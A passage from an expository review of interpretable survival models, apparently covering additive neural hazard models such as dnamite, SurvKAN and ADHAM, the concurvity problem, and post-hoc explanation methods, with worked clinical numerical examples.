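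At the cohort level, a reader looks at each curve's shape and its importance, usually the curve's average distance from zero across patients. Ramachandram, Löffler and colleagues point out in *Predicting Post-Discharge Foot Complications for People with Diabetes in Ontario* that importance gives only the size of an effect, so the curve is needed for its direction. Their model handles competing events and learns a separate curve for each combination of covariate and event type.

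Each covariate's contribution for a patient is the height of its curve at that patient's value. If age contributes 0.4, temperature 0.5 and heart rate −0.1, the sum is 0.8, and the patient's hazard is exp(0.8), or 2.2, times that of someone whose contributions sum to zero.

Pair terms make covariate curves harder to interpret, because a covariate's own curve no longer holds its whole contribution. Van Ness and Udell (2025) describe two conventions in *dnamite*. A modeller can fit the single curves first and freeze them before fitting the pairs, or fit everything together and then move any part of a pair term that a single curve could express into that curve. The two conventions can produce different age curves for models with similar predictions.

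A curve that shows the model exactly can still misrepresent the patients. In the stomach cancer model, high salt intake appeared protective, which contradicts earlier research. Peroni and colleagues suggest that patients reported their salt intake unreliably, or that people with stomach trouble had already cut down. The plot at least makes this unexpected effect visible. They also computed approximate Shapley values for the same model and found that the effect of gender reversed around the average age, which they did not see in the model's own plots. They attribute the reversal to the post-hoc method, but it may partly reflect how Shapley values treat pair terms. The model included a gender–age pair, and Shapley values give each covariate half of every pair term.

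### Predicting the event probability directly

The dnamite package does not model the hazard. It picks K times, spread over the observed event times, and predicts the probability of the event by each one:

P(T ≤ tₖ | x) = sigmoid(β₀ₖ + f₁ₖ(x₁) + … + fₚₖ(xₚ))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, so each curve's height is a contribution to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. A clinician can read off, for example, how much a creatinine value adds to the log-odds of dying within 90 days. Like survival probabilities, these curves are not affected by selection among survivors. The same contribution changes the probability by different amounts depending on the patient's starting probability. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 10% to about 15%, and a probability of 50% to about 62%. The formula also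 does not guarantee that the predicted probability rises from one time to the next.

Training in effect minimises the Brier score at the K times, whereas the Cox loss depends only on how patients compare with each other. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell), the paper behind the package, reports predictive performance comparable with that of earlier models, better calibration (closer agreement between predicted and observed frequencies), and curves closer to the truth on simulated data.

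The package also cuts each continuous covariate into bins with about equal numbers of patients and adds a bin for missing values, so a missing test gets its own visible contribution. In the package's example, which uses 36,639 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database, inspired oxygen is missing for 81%. A smoothing setting blends neighbouring bins, so a jump in a curve may depend partly on that setting. The package fits several models on different splits of the data so that its plots can include error estimates.

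### SurvKAN

Mastroleo, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *SurvKAN*, use a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which every connection carries its own learned one-variable function and every node simply adds. The inputs are the covariates and time, and the output is the log-hazard, so there is no separate baseline to estimate. What a reader can learn from the functions depends on the hidden layer, which has between zero and three nodes. With none,

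log h(t | x) = φ₁(x₁) + … + φₚ(xₚ) + φₜ(t)

This reads just like CoxNAM, with the baseline hazard drawn as one more curve. Because time has a term to itself, hazard ratios stay constant. With one hidden node, the sum passes through a further learned function:

log h(t | x) = ψ(φ₁(x₁) + … + φₚ(xₚ) + φₜ(t))

Hazard ratios can now change over time, but the height of a covariate's curve no longer equals its contribution to the log-hazard. If ψ flattens at high values, a one-unit rise on the age curve might add 0.8 to the log-hazard of a low-risk patient and 0.1 to that of a high-risk one. Mastroleo and colleagues present the functions as showing each covariate's effect on the log-hazard, which is exactly true only when there is no hidden layer. TimeNAM's surfaces are still exact contributions at each time, though they are harder to draw and read.

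SurvKAN had the best average C-index on four of ten public datasets, including one tie. Its average gain ranged from 1.0 to 2.3% across groups of rival models. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. On data from patients with a chronic liver disease, for example, SurvKAN scored 0.742 ± 0.102 and the Cox model 0.721 ± 0.123.

### Odds-structured regression

Versnjak, Welte and colleagues (2026), in *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction*, also work with the log-odds of the event by time t. In the version that did best on SUPPORT2, a fuller release of the SUPPORT data, the log-odds are

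L(x, t) = z₁(x) + z₂(x) × (log t − log t₀)

An ordinary neural network computes z₁ and z₂ from all the covariates together. The log-odds of the event equal z₁ at the reference time t₀, and z₂ sets how fast they grow over time. If z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0.8, the patient has a 27% chance of the event by t₀ and a 47% chance by three times t₀.

The model is additive in its two outputs but not in the covariates, so it has no covariate curves. Its explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes each output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Two passes give a patient's contributions at every time, which makes the method far faster than those that query the model repeatedly. However, each contribution must follow a straight line in log t, so a covariate's effect on a patient's log-odds cannot rise for a month and then fade, even if the data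 support that pattern.

On SUPPORT2, this model had a C-index of 0.83, against 0.81 for CoxNAM and 0.80 for Cox. These scores are not comparable with TimeNA2M's 0.62 on the smaller version of the dataset, because SUPPORT2 has 67 features, including doctors' estimates of prognosis. In 160 patients with a narrowed aorta, the Cox model did better, with 0.68 against 0.64, but the intervals were very wide.

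Versnjak and colleagues also tested how well each model's importance scores picked out established risk markers on SUPPORT2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.89, Cox coefficients 0.78 and CoxNAM 0.76. The markers included a coma score and two general severity scores, which overlap. An additive model can divide credit among overlapping covariates in many ways, which may partly explain CoxNAM's low score.

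### Concurvity

The Glasgow Coma Scale scores eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, with higher scores for more alert patients. Suppose every patient in a cohort has a speech score one point above their eye score, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Three additive models fit the data as follows, with contributions on the log-hazard scale.

| Eye score / speech score | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 5 |
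|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, eye curve | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Model A, speech curve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, eye curve | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Model B, speech curve | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Model C, eye curve | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model C, speech curve | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Sum, all models | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

All the curves are centered, and the three models make identical predictions for this cohort, so no accuracy score can distinguish them. But speech is irrelevant in model A, and in model C, patients who open their eyes are at higher risk. The models' predictions differ only for patients unlike any in the cohort. For example, a woman who is fully awake but has lost most of her speech to a stroke might score 4 for eyes and 2 for speech. Model A predicts 0.55 times the average patient's hazard for her, model B predicts the average, and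 model C predicts six times the average.

Concurvity occurs when some function of one covariate can be approximated by a combination of functions of the others. A modeller can then add a multiple of that function to one curve and subtract the same multiple from the rest, with little effect on the predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that flexible networks make the problem worse than it was with splines. It also arises in real data. The MIMIC-III covariates in the dnamite example include both the total coma score and its three components, and one patient's average total of 11.889 is the sum of the component averages, 3.667, 5.889 and 2.333.

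*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population, where one covariate really is a function of another, from concurvity in the sample, where networks are flexible enough to produce matching values at the training points. Only concurvity in the sample can disappear as the number of patients grows. When covariates are related but not exactly dependent, their curves can in principle be found, but errors in the curves grow as the covariates become more closely related.

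Fitting the curves with several methods is a useful check. In *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), four quite different additive methods produced very similar curves on one benchmark. The paper concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. That rule fails under strong concurvity, as the paper acknowledges, because models A and C could both be fully trained and still disagree.

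### Penalties and selection, and what they cost

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average over all pairs of |Corr(fⱼ(xⱼ), fₖ(xₖ))|

Siems and colleagues prove that if all the curves' outputs are uncorrelated, perfect concurvity is impossible. In the coma example, the penalty rules out models B and C, whose eye and speech contributions are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated. It allows model A, but also its mirror image, in which speech has the whole effect and the eye curve is flat. The mirror image gives the stroke patient 1.8 times the average hazard, more than three times model A's figure. In a simulation with two identical covariates, Siems and colleagues likewise found that the networks could use either one. When the correlation was 0.9, the networks more often used the covariate that mattered.

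The loss of accuracy varies. On California house prices, the penalty cut the average correlation between contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the prediction error by about 10%. It also made the importance scores of correlated covariates more consistent across 60 random starting points. Siems and colleagues report little loss of accuracy at moderate strengths on their other datasets, which included SUPPORT2 and two intensive-care databases, but those tests used yes-or-no outcomes without censoring. Choosing λ requires training the model many times.

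Two covariate curves can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues simulated two covariates with a correlation of 0.9. Each had a small negative effect of its own, and the two had a larger joint effect that rose with both. Strengthening the penalty made the learned curves less correlated, but they stayed related in a nonlinear way, so the separate effect of each covariate remained unclear.

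Other methods drop covariates. In dnamite, a learned gate between 0 and 1 multiplies each curve, and a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes some of them to zero. Van Ness and Udell (2024) designed an earlier survival model, DyS, to use only a few covariates. A shorter list is easier to read, but a covariate left off it may still be related to survival. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on X₁, X₅ and X₆, where X₅ was nearly a function of X₃. Networks given those three covariates had an average error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for networks given X₃ instead of X₅. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so a selection method could easily choose the wrong set.

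Zhang and colleagues therefore favour showing experts several equally good models instead of one. This is the most transparent remedy for the coma example, since it would reveal that the data cannot separate the effect of eye opening from that of speech, but it gives a busy clinician several charts to compare. A modeller could instead keep only the total coma score, but would lose any difference between its parts. Ketenci and colleagues train each curve in their ADHAM model on its own, so that no other covariate can absorb part of its effect, but each curve then also includes the effects of anything correlated with its covariate.

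### Why one additive model gives no subgroup explanation

An additive model has one temperature curve for all patients. Suppose fever triples the hazard in patients with few white blood cells and makes no difference in others. The single curve would give a hazard ratio between 1 and 3, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Averaging the contributions within each group would give different results, but only because the groups have different covariate values. The averages could not show that a covariate has a different effect in one group.

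*CoxSE* (2024) similarly argues that additive networks underfit in most cases because they cannot represent interactions. A pair term for temperature and white cell count would fix the fever example. TimeNA2M has such a term for chemotherapy and radiotherapy in breast cancer, and it assigns a higher risk to patients who had chemotherapy alone than to those who had both or only radiotherapy. But clinical subgroups often involve more than two covariates. The 14 covariates of SUPPORT form 91 pairs and 1,001 sets of four, far too many to plot.

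CoxSE computes each patient's coefficients from all of that patient's covariates. Each patient gets an individual explanation, but the cohort no longer has a single curve per covariate. ADHAM keeps one shared curve per covariate and adds patient groups, each with its own weights on the curves.

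## How the ADHAM model explains risk at all three levels

In ADHAM, short for Additive Deep Hazard Analysis Mixtures, Ketenci and colleagues combine three trainable parts:

- **Curves.** Each covariate has a small neural network that takes the covariate's value and the time and returns a hazard, hⱼ(t | xⱼ).
- **Subgroup weights.** A table called β has one row per subgroup and one column per covariate. The weights in a row are never negative and add up to 1.
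- **Memberships.** Another network takes all of a patient's covariates and returns a share for each subgroup, mₖ(x). These shares also add up to 1.

Nobody defines the subgroups in advance. The researchers start with 100 and let training determine what each one weights and who belongs to it. The patient's hazard is

h(t | x) = Σₖ Σⱼ mₖ(x) × βₖⱼ × hⱼ(t | xⱼ)

Each level of explanation is part of this formula. At the population level, it is the curve hⱼ(t | xⱼ), which is the same for everyone with the same value of covariate j. At the subgroup level, it is βₖⱼ × hⱼ(t | xⱼ), so row k of β ranks the covariates for subgroup k. Ketenci and colleagues print a heat map of β beside one of each subgroup's average measurements, so readers can check whether a subgroup's heavily weighted covariates are also abnormal.

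The patient level comes from adding up over the subgroups first:

wⱼ(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) × βₖⱼ

h(t | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) × hⱼ(t | xⱼ)

Each term of the last sum is one covariate's contribution to the patient's hazard at time t, and the contributions add up exactly to that hazard. Because the weights wⱼ(x) add up to 1, the hazard is a weighted average of the curves. Computing the contributions takes no more work than making the prediction.

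### One patient's hazard, step by step

Suppose a model has three covariates and two subgroups, and the subgroups' weights on heart rate are 0.7 and 0.1. A patient whose memberships in those subgroups are 0.8 and 0.2 has a weight on heart rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58.

| | Heart rate | White cell count | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in subgroup 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight in subgroup 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
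| Patient's weight | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Hazard on the curve, per day | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Contribution to her hazard | 0.0058 | 0.00088 | 0.0004 |

Her hazard is 0.00708 a day, the sum of the bottom row, so about 7 in 1,000 such patients would die in a day. Heart rate accounts for 82% of her hazard.

Neither β nor the memberships depend on time, so the shares change only when the curves do. If by day 300 the heart rate and white cell curves have fallen to 0.001 and the age curve has risen to 0.003, her contributions are 0.00058, 0.00022 and 0.0006. These add up to a hazard of 0.0014, with age the largest part. ADHAM can therefore attribute one patient's risk to an acute problem this week and to age or cancer later.

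The same split works for survival. Each curve implies its own survival function, and the patient's survival is the product of these functions, each raised to the power of her weight for that curve. If the hazards in the table stayed constant for 100 days, the three curves would imply survival of 37%, 67% and 82%, and her survival would be 0.37^0.58 × 0.67^0.22 × 0.82^0.20, or about 49%.

### Training the curves apart from the weights

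Ketenci and colleagues train the model in a loop:

1. Draw 512 patients and, for each, 64 random times between the start and end of that patient's observation.
2. Adjust each covariate's curve to raise the likelihood of the patients' outcomes, as if that covariate were the only one on record.
3. Combine the current curves into patient hazards, and adjust β and the membership network to raise the likelihood of the full model. Leave the curves alone.
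4. Repeat, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of validation patients.

ADHAM uses the random times to approximate the cumulative hazard, as in Deep Hazard Analysis. For example, if a patient died on day 20, and a curve gives her a hazard of 0.010 on that day and an average of 0.012 at the random times, her log-likelihood is log(0.010) − 20 × 0.012, or −4.85. If she had been censored on day 20, it would have been −0.24, because only the cumulative hazard would count.

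The researchers separated the two steps because joint training had spoiled the explanations. The causes were concurvity and the membership network, which receives every covariate. Under joint training, the part of the hazard labelled "temperature" could become an arbitrary function of all the covariates, and the researchers expected this to get worse as the number of subgroups grew. Under separate training, the mixture can only reweight the curves.

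### Two regularisers

When they train β and the memberships, Ketenci and colleagues also subtract two terms from the log-likelihood. One is an overlap penalty, the average over all pairs of patients x and x′ in the batch of

Σₖ mₖ(x) × mₖ(x′)

Two patients who both have memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 overlap by 0.68, while patients who belong wholly to different subgroups do not overlap. The penalty's stated aim is to send patients to distinct subgroups with high confidence. In practice, it mainly rewards subgroups of equal total size, which spreads patients out but does little for confidence in a large batch. With two subgroups and 512 patients, the average overlap is 0.499 if half of the patients belong wholly to each subgroup and 0.500 if every patient is split evenly between the two.

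The other term is the average over patients of Σⱼ wⱼ(x) × log wⱼ(x), the negative of the entropy of the patient's weights. Subtracting it rewards even weights. The weights of the patient in the table have an entropy of 0.97, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights and 0 when one covariate has all the weight. Ketenci and colleagues want the model to use many covariates during training instead of relying on a few early on. But the term applies until training ends, so the final weights are also more even than the likelihood alone would make them. If a patient's risk is spread over eight covariates, a reader cannot tell how much of that spread comes from the data and how much from the entropy term.

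Regularisation improves the ranking of patients but makes the predicted probabilities slightly less accurate. The reward for evenness may explain both effects, since it brings in more covariates but also pulls each patient's hazard towards the unweighted average of that patient's curves.

### Merging subgroups

Most mixture models require the modeller to choose the number of subgroups in advance, which usually means training several models. ADHAM starts with too many and merges similar ones after training. The justification is a short proof. If subgroups 1 and 2 have the same row of weights, β₁ⱼ = β₂ⱼ for every j, their joint share of the hazard is

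m₁(x) × Σⱼ β₁ⱼ hⱼ + m₂(x) × Σⱼ β₂ⱼ hⱼ = (m₁(x) + m₂(x)) × Σⱼ β₁ⱼ hⱼ

A single subgroup with that row and the combined membership therefore gives every patient the same hazard as before, so the likelihood does not change.

Trained rows are almost never identical, so Ketenci and colleagues merge those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. They call the measure a correlation, but it is the cosine of the angle between the rows:

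ρ = Σⱼ β₁ⱼ β₂ⱼ / √(Σⱼ β₁ⱼ² × Σⱼ β₂ⱼ²)

The similarity between two rows is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no covariates. The two rows in the example have a similarity of 0.38. The experiments on the SUPPORT data tested five thresholds and measured the C-index at three horizons, the times by which a quarter, half and three quarters of the events had happened.

| Threshold | Subgroups left | C-index at the three horizons |
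|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.660, 0.630, 0.620 |
| 0.8 | 24 to 40 | 0.660, 0.629, 0.620 |
| 0.75 | 17 to 30 | 0.660, 0.629, 0.619 |
| 0.7 | 14 to 23 | 0.660, 0.629, 0.619 |
| 0.65 | 11 to 19 | 0.659, 0.629, 0.619 |

Most of the 100 subgroups were therefore redundant for prediction. It is unclear how many subgroups the patients fall into, because the count varied almost twofold at the same threshold, presumably between the five cross-validation splits. The researchers also tested no threshold below 0.65, so it is unknown whether three subgroups, or one, would have predicted as well.

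The merging rule can also join dissimilar rows, because the published pseudocode combines two sets of subgroups whenever they share a member. Suppose a third subgroup has the weights (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), halfway between the two rows of the example. Its similarity is 0.85 to one of them and 0.82 to the other, so at a threshold of 0.8 all three would merge, although the original two have a similarity of only 0.38. Everyone would then have the same weights, leaving no subgroup-level explanation. With 100 subgroups spread over many covariates, such chains of merges are a real possibility, so a careful user would compare the rows inside each merged subgroup.

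### Each curve is an unadjusted association

ADHAM's design leads to several limits that Ketenci and colleagues do not list. The derivations and example numbers in this and the next four subsections are not theirs, but readers can check them against the model's equations.

A curve trained without the other covariates cannot adjust for them. With enough data, it approaches the average hazard among patients who share a value of its covariate and are still under observation, whatever causes their risk. In the cohort with diabetes, heart failure and glucose meters, the meter has no effect on risk, yet its ADHAM curve starts at 0.285 a year for owners and 0.165 for everyone else, even if the hospital also records diabetes. An additive model that includes both meter ownership and diabetes could leave the meter curve flat.

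The membership network can still correct the prediction by giving almost no weight to the meter and nearly all of it to the two diseases. The population plot would then show a steep meter curve that the model hardly uses. The relative risks in CoxNAM depend only on the curves, but in ADHAM they also depend on the weights, so a reader needs both.

The curves also reflect selection among survivors. Every patient's hazard in this cohort is constant, but by year five the meter curve has fallen to 0.233 for owners and 0.144 for non-owners because the sickest patients in both groups have died.

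In return, the curves are stable, and Ketenci and colleagues got similar ones in repeated runs. They show how patients with a given covariate value fared, but not what that covariate adds once the others are known.

### The hazard stays within the range of the curves

ADHAM predicts a patient's hazard as a weighted average of curves, so the prediction cannot exceed the highest curve. Eva, who has both diabetes and heart failure, has a true hazard of 0.4 a year. At the start of follow-up, the diabetes curve is 0.3 because it averages over patients with and without heart failure, and the heart failure curve is 0.3 because it averages over patients with and without diabetes. Her meter curve is at most 0.285, so her predicted hazard cannot exceed 0.3 whatever the weights. A patient with neither disease has a true hazard of 0.1, but his lowest curve is 0.15, so his predicted hazard is at least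 0.15. The two patients' true hazards differ by a factor of four, while ADHAM's predictions for them differ by at most a factor of two.

The ceiling also falls over time. By year five, the diabetes curve gives a hazard of about 0.25, because few of the patients most like Eva remain alive. Her own hazard is still 0.4.

More independent risk factors make this worse. With three conditions that each double the hazard, the true range is eightfold, but the range of the curves is still twofold. Clinical covariates are seldom independent, which reduces the problem. For example, patients with very low blood pressure tend to have other failing organs, so the unadjusted blood pressure curve already includes much of that extra risk. The problem most affects patients with an unusual combination of conditions, who may be the ones for whom a doctor most wants an explanation. The settings that Ketenci and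 colleagues tried include an option to add a constant, which their equations do not describe, so their code may differ slightly from this analysis.

### A normal value still contributes hazard

ADHAM has no reference patient. Additive hazards models in the older statistical tradition do. In the version that *Communication-efficient distributed hazard difference estimation for heterogeneous multi-site survival data* (2026) uses, the hazard is

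h(t | x) = h₀(t) + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard of a patient whose covariates are all zero, and each coefficient is the absolute change in hazard per unit of its covariate. If the modeller codes normal values as zero, a normal reading adds nothing to the hazard and a protective one lowers it.

ADHAM divides the whole hazard among the covariates, and every contribution is positive. Suppose the patient in the table recovers, and all three of her curves give a low hazard of 0.002. If her weights stay the same, heart rate still contributes 58% of her hazard, although her heart rate is normal. A bar chart of the shares would look much as it did when her heart rate was high, even though her total hazard is lower.

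The sign of a contribution can mislead a doctor about whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Age contributed 0.0004 of the original patient's hazard of 0.00708, which looks like a small harm. But the age curve was the lowest of the three, so its weight pulled the average down. Moving that weight to heart rate would have raised her hazard by 0.20 × (0.010 − 0.002), or 0.0016. Shapley values avoid this confusion because they add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction, so a factor that lowers risk can have a negative value.

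Ketenci (2025), in *Forecasting Tasks from Electronic Health Record Data*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on ADHAM, suggests that clinicians could adjust follow-up or treatment according to the source of a patient's risk. But the largest contribution does not reliably identify that source unless the display also shows the curve's height at a normal value.

### The weight on one covariate depends on all the others

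The membership network reads the whole record, so changing one measurement can change every contribution. Suppose the patient's white cell count worsens, which doubles the value of its curve from 0.004 to 0.008 and shifts her memberships to 0.3 and 0.7. Her weights become 0.28, 0.27 and 0.45, and her contributions become 0.0028, 0.00216 and 0.0009. The contribution of heart rate halves although her heart rate has not changed. Her total hazard falls from 0.00708 to 0.00586, even though the only covariate that changed now has a higher curve value. Training on real patients might make such a reversal rare, but the formula does not rule it out. In a single-curve additive model, a patient's hazard always moves in the same direction as the curve.

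This dependence also lets ADHAM represent interactions. Suppose the daily hazard is 0.03 for patients with both fever and a low white cell count, and 0.01 for everyone else. If half the patients have each condition, independently, both curves give 0.02 for the abnormal value and 0.01 for the normal one. ADHAM can match the hazard of 0.01 for a patient with fever and a normal white cell count by putting all the weight on the white cell curve, but it gives only 0.02 for a patient with both conditions. It therefore correctly shows no effect of fever when the white cell count is normal, but when the count is low, it shows fever doubling the hazard instead of tripling it.

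Despite this success, the model's explanation is strange. For the patient with fever and a normal white cell count, the model attributes the hazard entirely to the white cell count. For a patient with few white cells and a normal temperature, it attributes the hazard to temperature. A heavy weight can thus mean that a covariate's value is dangerous, or that it is normal and the model uses it to keep the prediction low. The paired heat maps help distinguish these cases by showing whether the weighted covariate is abnormal on average in the subgroup.

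### Different subgroups, same predictions

The rows of β look like a description of patient types, but many tables can fit the same patients equally well. Replace the second row of the example by the average of the two rows, and change the memberships from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4):

| | Heart rate | White cell count | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1, unchanged | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Subgroup 2, before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
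| Subgroup 2, after | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Patient's weights, before and after | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The patient's weights, contributions and hazard stay the same over time, but subgroup 2's most important covariate has changed from age to heart rate.

This works for a whole cohort if no patient has a larger share in subgroup 2 than in subgroup 1. If the old memberships are m₁ and m₂, the new ones are m₁ − m₂ and 2m₂. These add up to 1, and neither is negative because m₁ is at least m₂. A flexible membership network can learn either version, and both give the same likelihood.

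The second row can move away from the first without any such condition, until one of its weights reaches zero at (0, 0.317, 0.683). This patient's memberships are then about 0.83 and 0.17. In a cohort that meets the condition above, the weight of heart rate in subgroup 2 could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.4 without changing any prediction.

Mathematicians call this the non-uniqueness of matrix factorisation. The table of all patients' weights is the product of a table of memberships and β, and Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, note that such a table can typically be factored in infinitely many ways. One way to single out an answer is to choose the rows of β that enclose the patients' weights most tightly. That answer is unique if the patients are spread widely enough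 among the subgroups. The strongest form of this requirement is that every subgroup has at least one patient who belongs to it entirely. The number of subgroups must also equal the number of independent patterns in the table of weights, which is impossible for 100 subgroups on the 23 covariates of SUPPORT but could hold for the 11 to 19 left after merging. Barbarino and colleagues also show that patients must be spread more widely when the data are noisy, because a tiny error can change the answer completely if the cohort only just meets the basic requirement.

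ADHAM's training includes no rule about tightness. The reward for even weights is the same for both versions because it depends only on the patients' weights, which don't change. The overlap penalty differs. If memberships average 0.8 and 0.2 across a large cohort, the penalty is about 0.68 for the original version and 0.52 for the rewritten one. It is lower because the rewritten subgroups are closer in size, which is not evidence that they exist. The rewritten rows also have a similarity of 0.85, so a merging threshold of 0.8 would combine them but keep the original rows separate.

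The patient's weights are also ambiguous. In the first example, weights of 0.635 on heart rate, 0 on white cell count and 0.365 on age also give a hazard of 0.00708. If the three curves rose and fell in proportion, both sets of weights would fit her outcome equally well at every time. Differences in the curves' timing and the network's tendency to give similar patients similar weights narrow the choice, but may not determine a single set. The reward for even weights would favour 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20.

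So training the curves alone does not remove concurvity from the model. In the example with eye and speech scores that always move together, the two curves would give the same hazard for any given patient, so any division of weight between them would predict equally well. The weights can therefore change between training runs even though the curves are stable. Ketenci and colleagues compared only the curves when they retrained the model, so they did not test whether the weights β are also stable.

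Like ADHAM, *PROMISE-AD* (2026), a survival model for Alzheimer's disease, gives each patient soft weights over several learned parts, which in this case are patterns of hazard over time. The paper advises readers to treat these patterns as components of risk and not as "validated clinical subtypes", because the study had no independent labels to check them against. This advice applies at least as well to ADHAM's subgroups. A hospital that wanted to design care around one of these subgroups could retrain the model several times and check whether the same patients and covariates were grouped together each time.

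### Limits the researchers state

Ketenci and colleagues warn against reading the model causally and note that it will reproduce any bias in its training data. They want a better balance between ranking and calibration. ADHAM handles tables and time series but not images or free text, and models only one type of event. In their kidney cohort, where the event is acute kidney injury in hospital, a patient may die first, which a competing-risks model would account for.

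Ketenci's thesis describes further limits of all its methods. It assumes that future patients will resemble those in the training data, and it does not test how the models perform in minority groups. The models also treat every covariate as fully observed, with averages or medians in place of missing values. Since every covariate in ADHAM contributes some hazard, a blood test that nobody ordered will appear in the patient's explanation as part of the risk, which the thesis does not mention. The thesis also reports no evaluation with clinicians, so it offers no evidence on whether they would understand or trust these explanations.

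## Explaining an existing model after training

ADHAM explains only its own predictions, but many hospitals would rather explain a forest or neural network they already use. Post-hoc methods explain such a model by altering patient records and measuring how its output changes. ModelOriented's R package survex computes several of these explanations for any model that returns survival curves.

Post-hoc explanations depend heavily on which model output a method examines and which records it uses for comparison. Many of those records are synthetic, which makes the explanations less reliable when covariates are correlated.

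### Permutation importance over time

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one covariate:

1. Compute the model's Brier score for a set of patients at a chosen time.
2. Shuffle one covariate, such as age, so that each patient gets another patient's age and keeps the rest of their own record.
3. Compute the Brier score again. The increase is the importance of age at that time.
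4. Repeat for the other covariates and times.

Permutation importance compares a model's error on the same patients before and after shuffling a covariate's values. Because it measures error, it requires known outcomes and does not show whether the covariate raises or lowers risk.

If a model has learned the true hazards in the cohort where diabetes and heart failure each affect half the patients and double a constant hazard, shuffling diabetes raises its Brier score by 0.007 at one year, 0.028 at five years and 0.017 at ten. The importance of diabetes rises and falls for the same reason as its main effect on survival. In their 2025 review, Langbein and colleagues add that the growing share of censored patients also affects the score.

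Shuffling also creates implausible patients, such as one who cannot open her eyes but speaks normally, and the model's prediction for her may be unreliable. It also leaves uncertain how much each variable matters. In the coma example, models A, B and C make the same predictions, but shuffling the speech score does not worsen A's predictions and greatly worsens C's.

Langbein and colleagues describe two alternatives. Conditional importance replaces the covariate with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other covariates but no further information about the outcome. Leave-one-covariate-out importance drops the covariate and trains a new model. Both measure what a covariate adds to the others, which can be little even when the covariate matters. For example, a model without diabetes status can use ownership of a glucose meter instead, since 90% of diabetic patients own one,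 so diabetes looks less important than it is. Retraining also produces a different model from the one the hospital wanted to explain.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence shows the direction and shape of a covariate's effect. For covariate j set to the value v, it is

PD(t, v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ S(t | xⱼ = v, other covariates as in patient i)

An analyst can set every patient's temperature to 39.5 °C, use the model to predict each patient's 30-day survival, and average the predictions. Repeating this for other temperatures gives a curve. The predicted output is usually the survival probability, and subtracting the cohort's average prediction from the curve gives the covariate's main effect under the marginal reference.

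An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot leaves out the averaging and draws one curve per patient. In the earlier example, fever triples the daily hazard of 0.01 only in the half of patients with few white blood cells. Partial dependence on the hazard scale shows a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, which matches no patient, while an ICE plot shows half the curves rising to 0.03 and half staying flat. Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Langbein and colleagues also subtract from each curve the patient's prediction at a fixed reference value of the feature.

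Checking every pair of covariates by eye is impractical. Friedman's H-statistic measures the share of variation in a pair's joint partial dependence that the two separate curves do not explain. For one-year survival, the H-statistic between diabetes and heart failure is about 3%. There is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, and the statistic can exceed 100%.

These plots can reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. In the simulation of a treatment that first protected patients and later harmed them, the Cox model and the forest had similar Brier scores, but only the forest's partial dependence curves for treated and untreated patients crossed.

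The main weakness of partial dependence is its handling of correlated covariates. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated covariates that had equally strong but opposite effects on the hazard. For a random survival forest, partial dependence showed predicted survival changing by less than 0.2 for each covariate. This hid both effects, because the method averaged over many covariate combinations that rarely occurred in the training data.

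Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce this problem. The method divides a covariate's range into intervals with about equal numbers of patients. For the patients in each interval, it predicts survival with the covariate set to the interval's upper and lower edges, and averages the difference. Adding up these differences from left to right gives the curve. Each patient's value changes only slightly, so the altered records stay close to real ones. In the same simulation, ALE showed both strong effects in the right directions. But ALE cannot determine which of two overlapping covariates is responsible for an effect. For the three coma models, it would produce three different pairs of curves, because each model learned different effects.

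### SurvSHAP and groups of similar curves

SurvSHAP, by Alabdallah and colleagues, explains subgroups. Despite its name, it is a different method from SurvSHAP(t), which explains individual patients and comes from another team. Langbein and colleagues describe its steps in their review:

1. Predict a survival curve for every patient with the existing model.
2. Reduce each curve to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the curves differ.
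3. Group patients with similar numbers, and use log-rank tests, which compare survival between groups, to count how many pairs of groups differ. Choose the largest number of groups that gives the highest share of distinct pairs.
4. Train a random forest to predict a patient's group from the covariates.
5. Compute Shapley values for this second model.

The output is the second model's prediction of group membership, and the reference is its average prediction.

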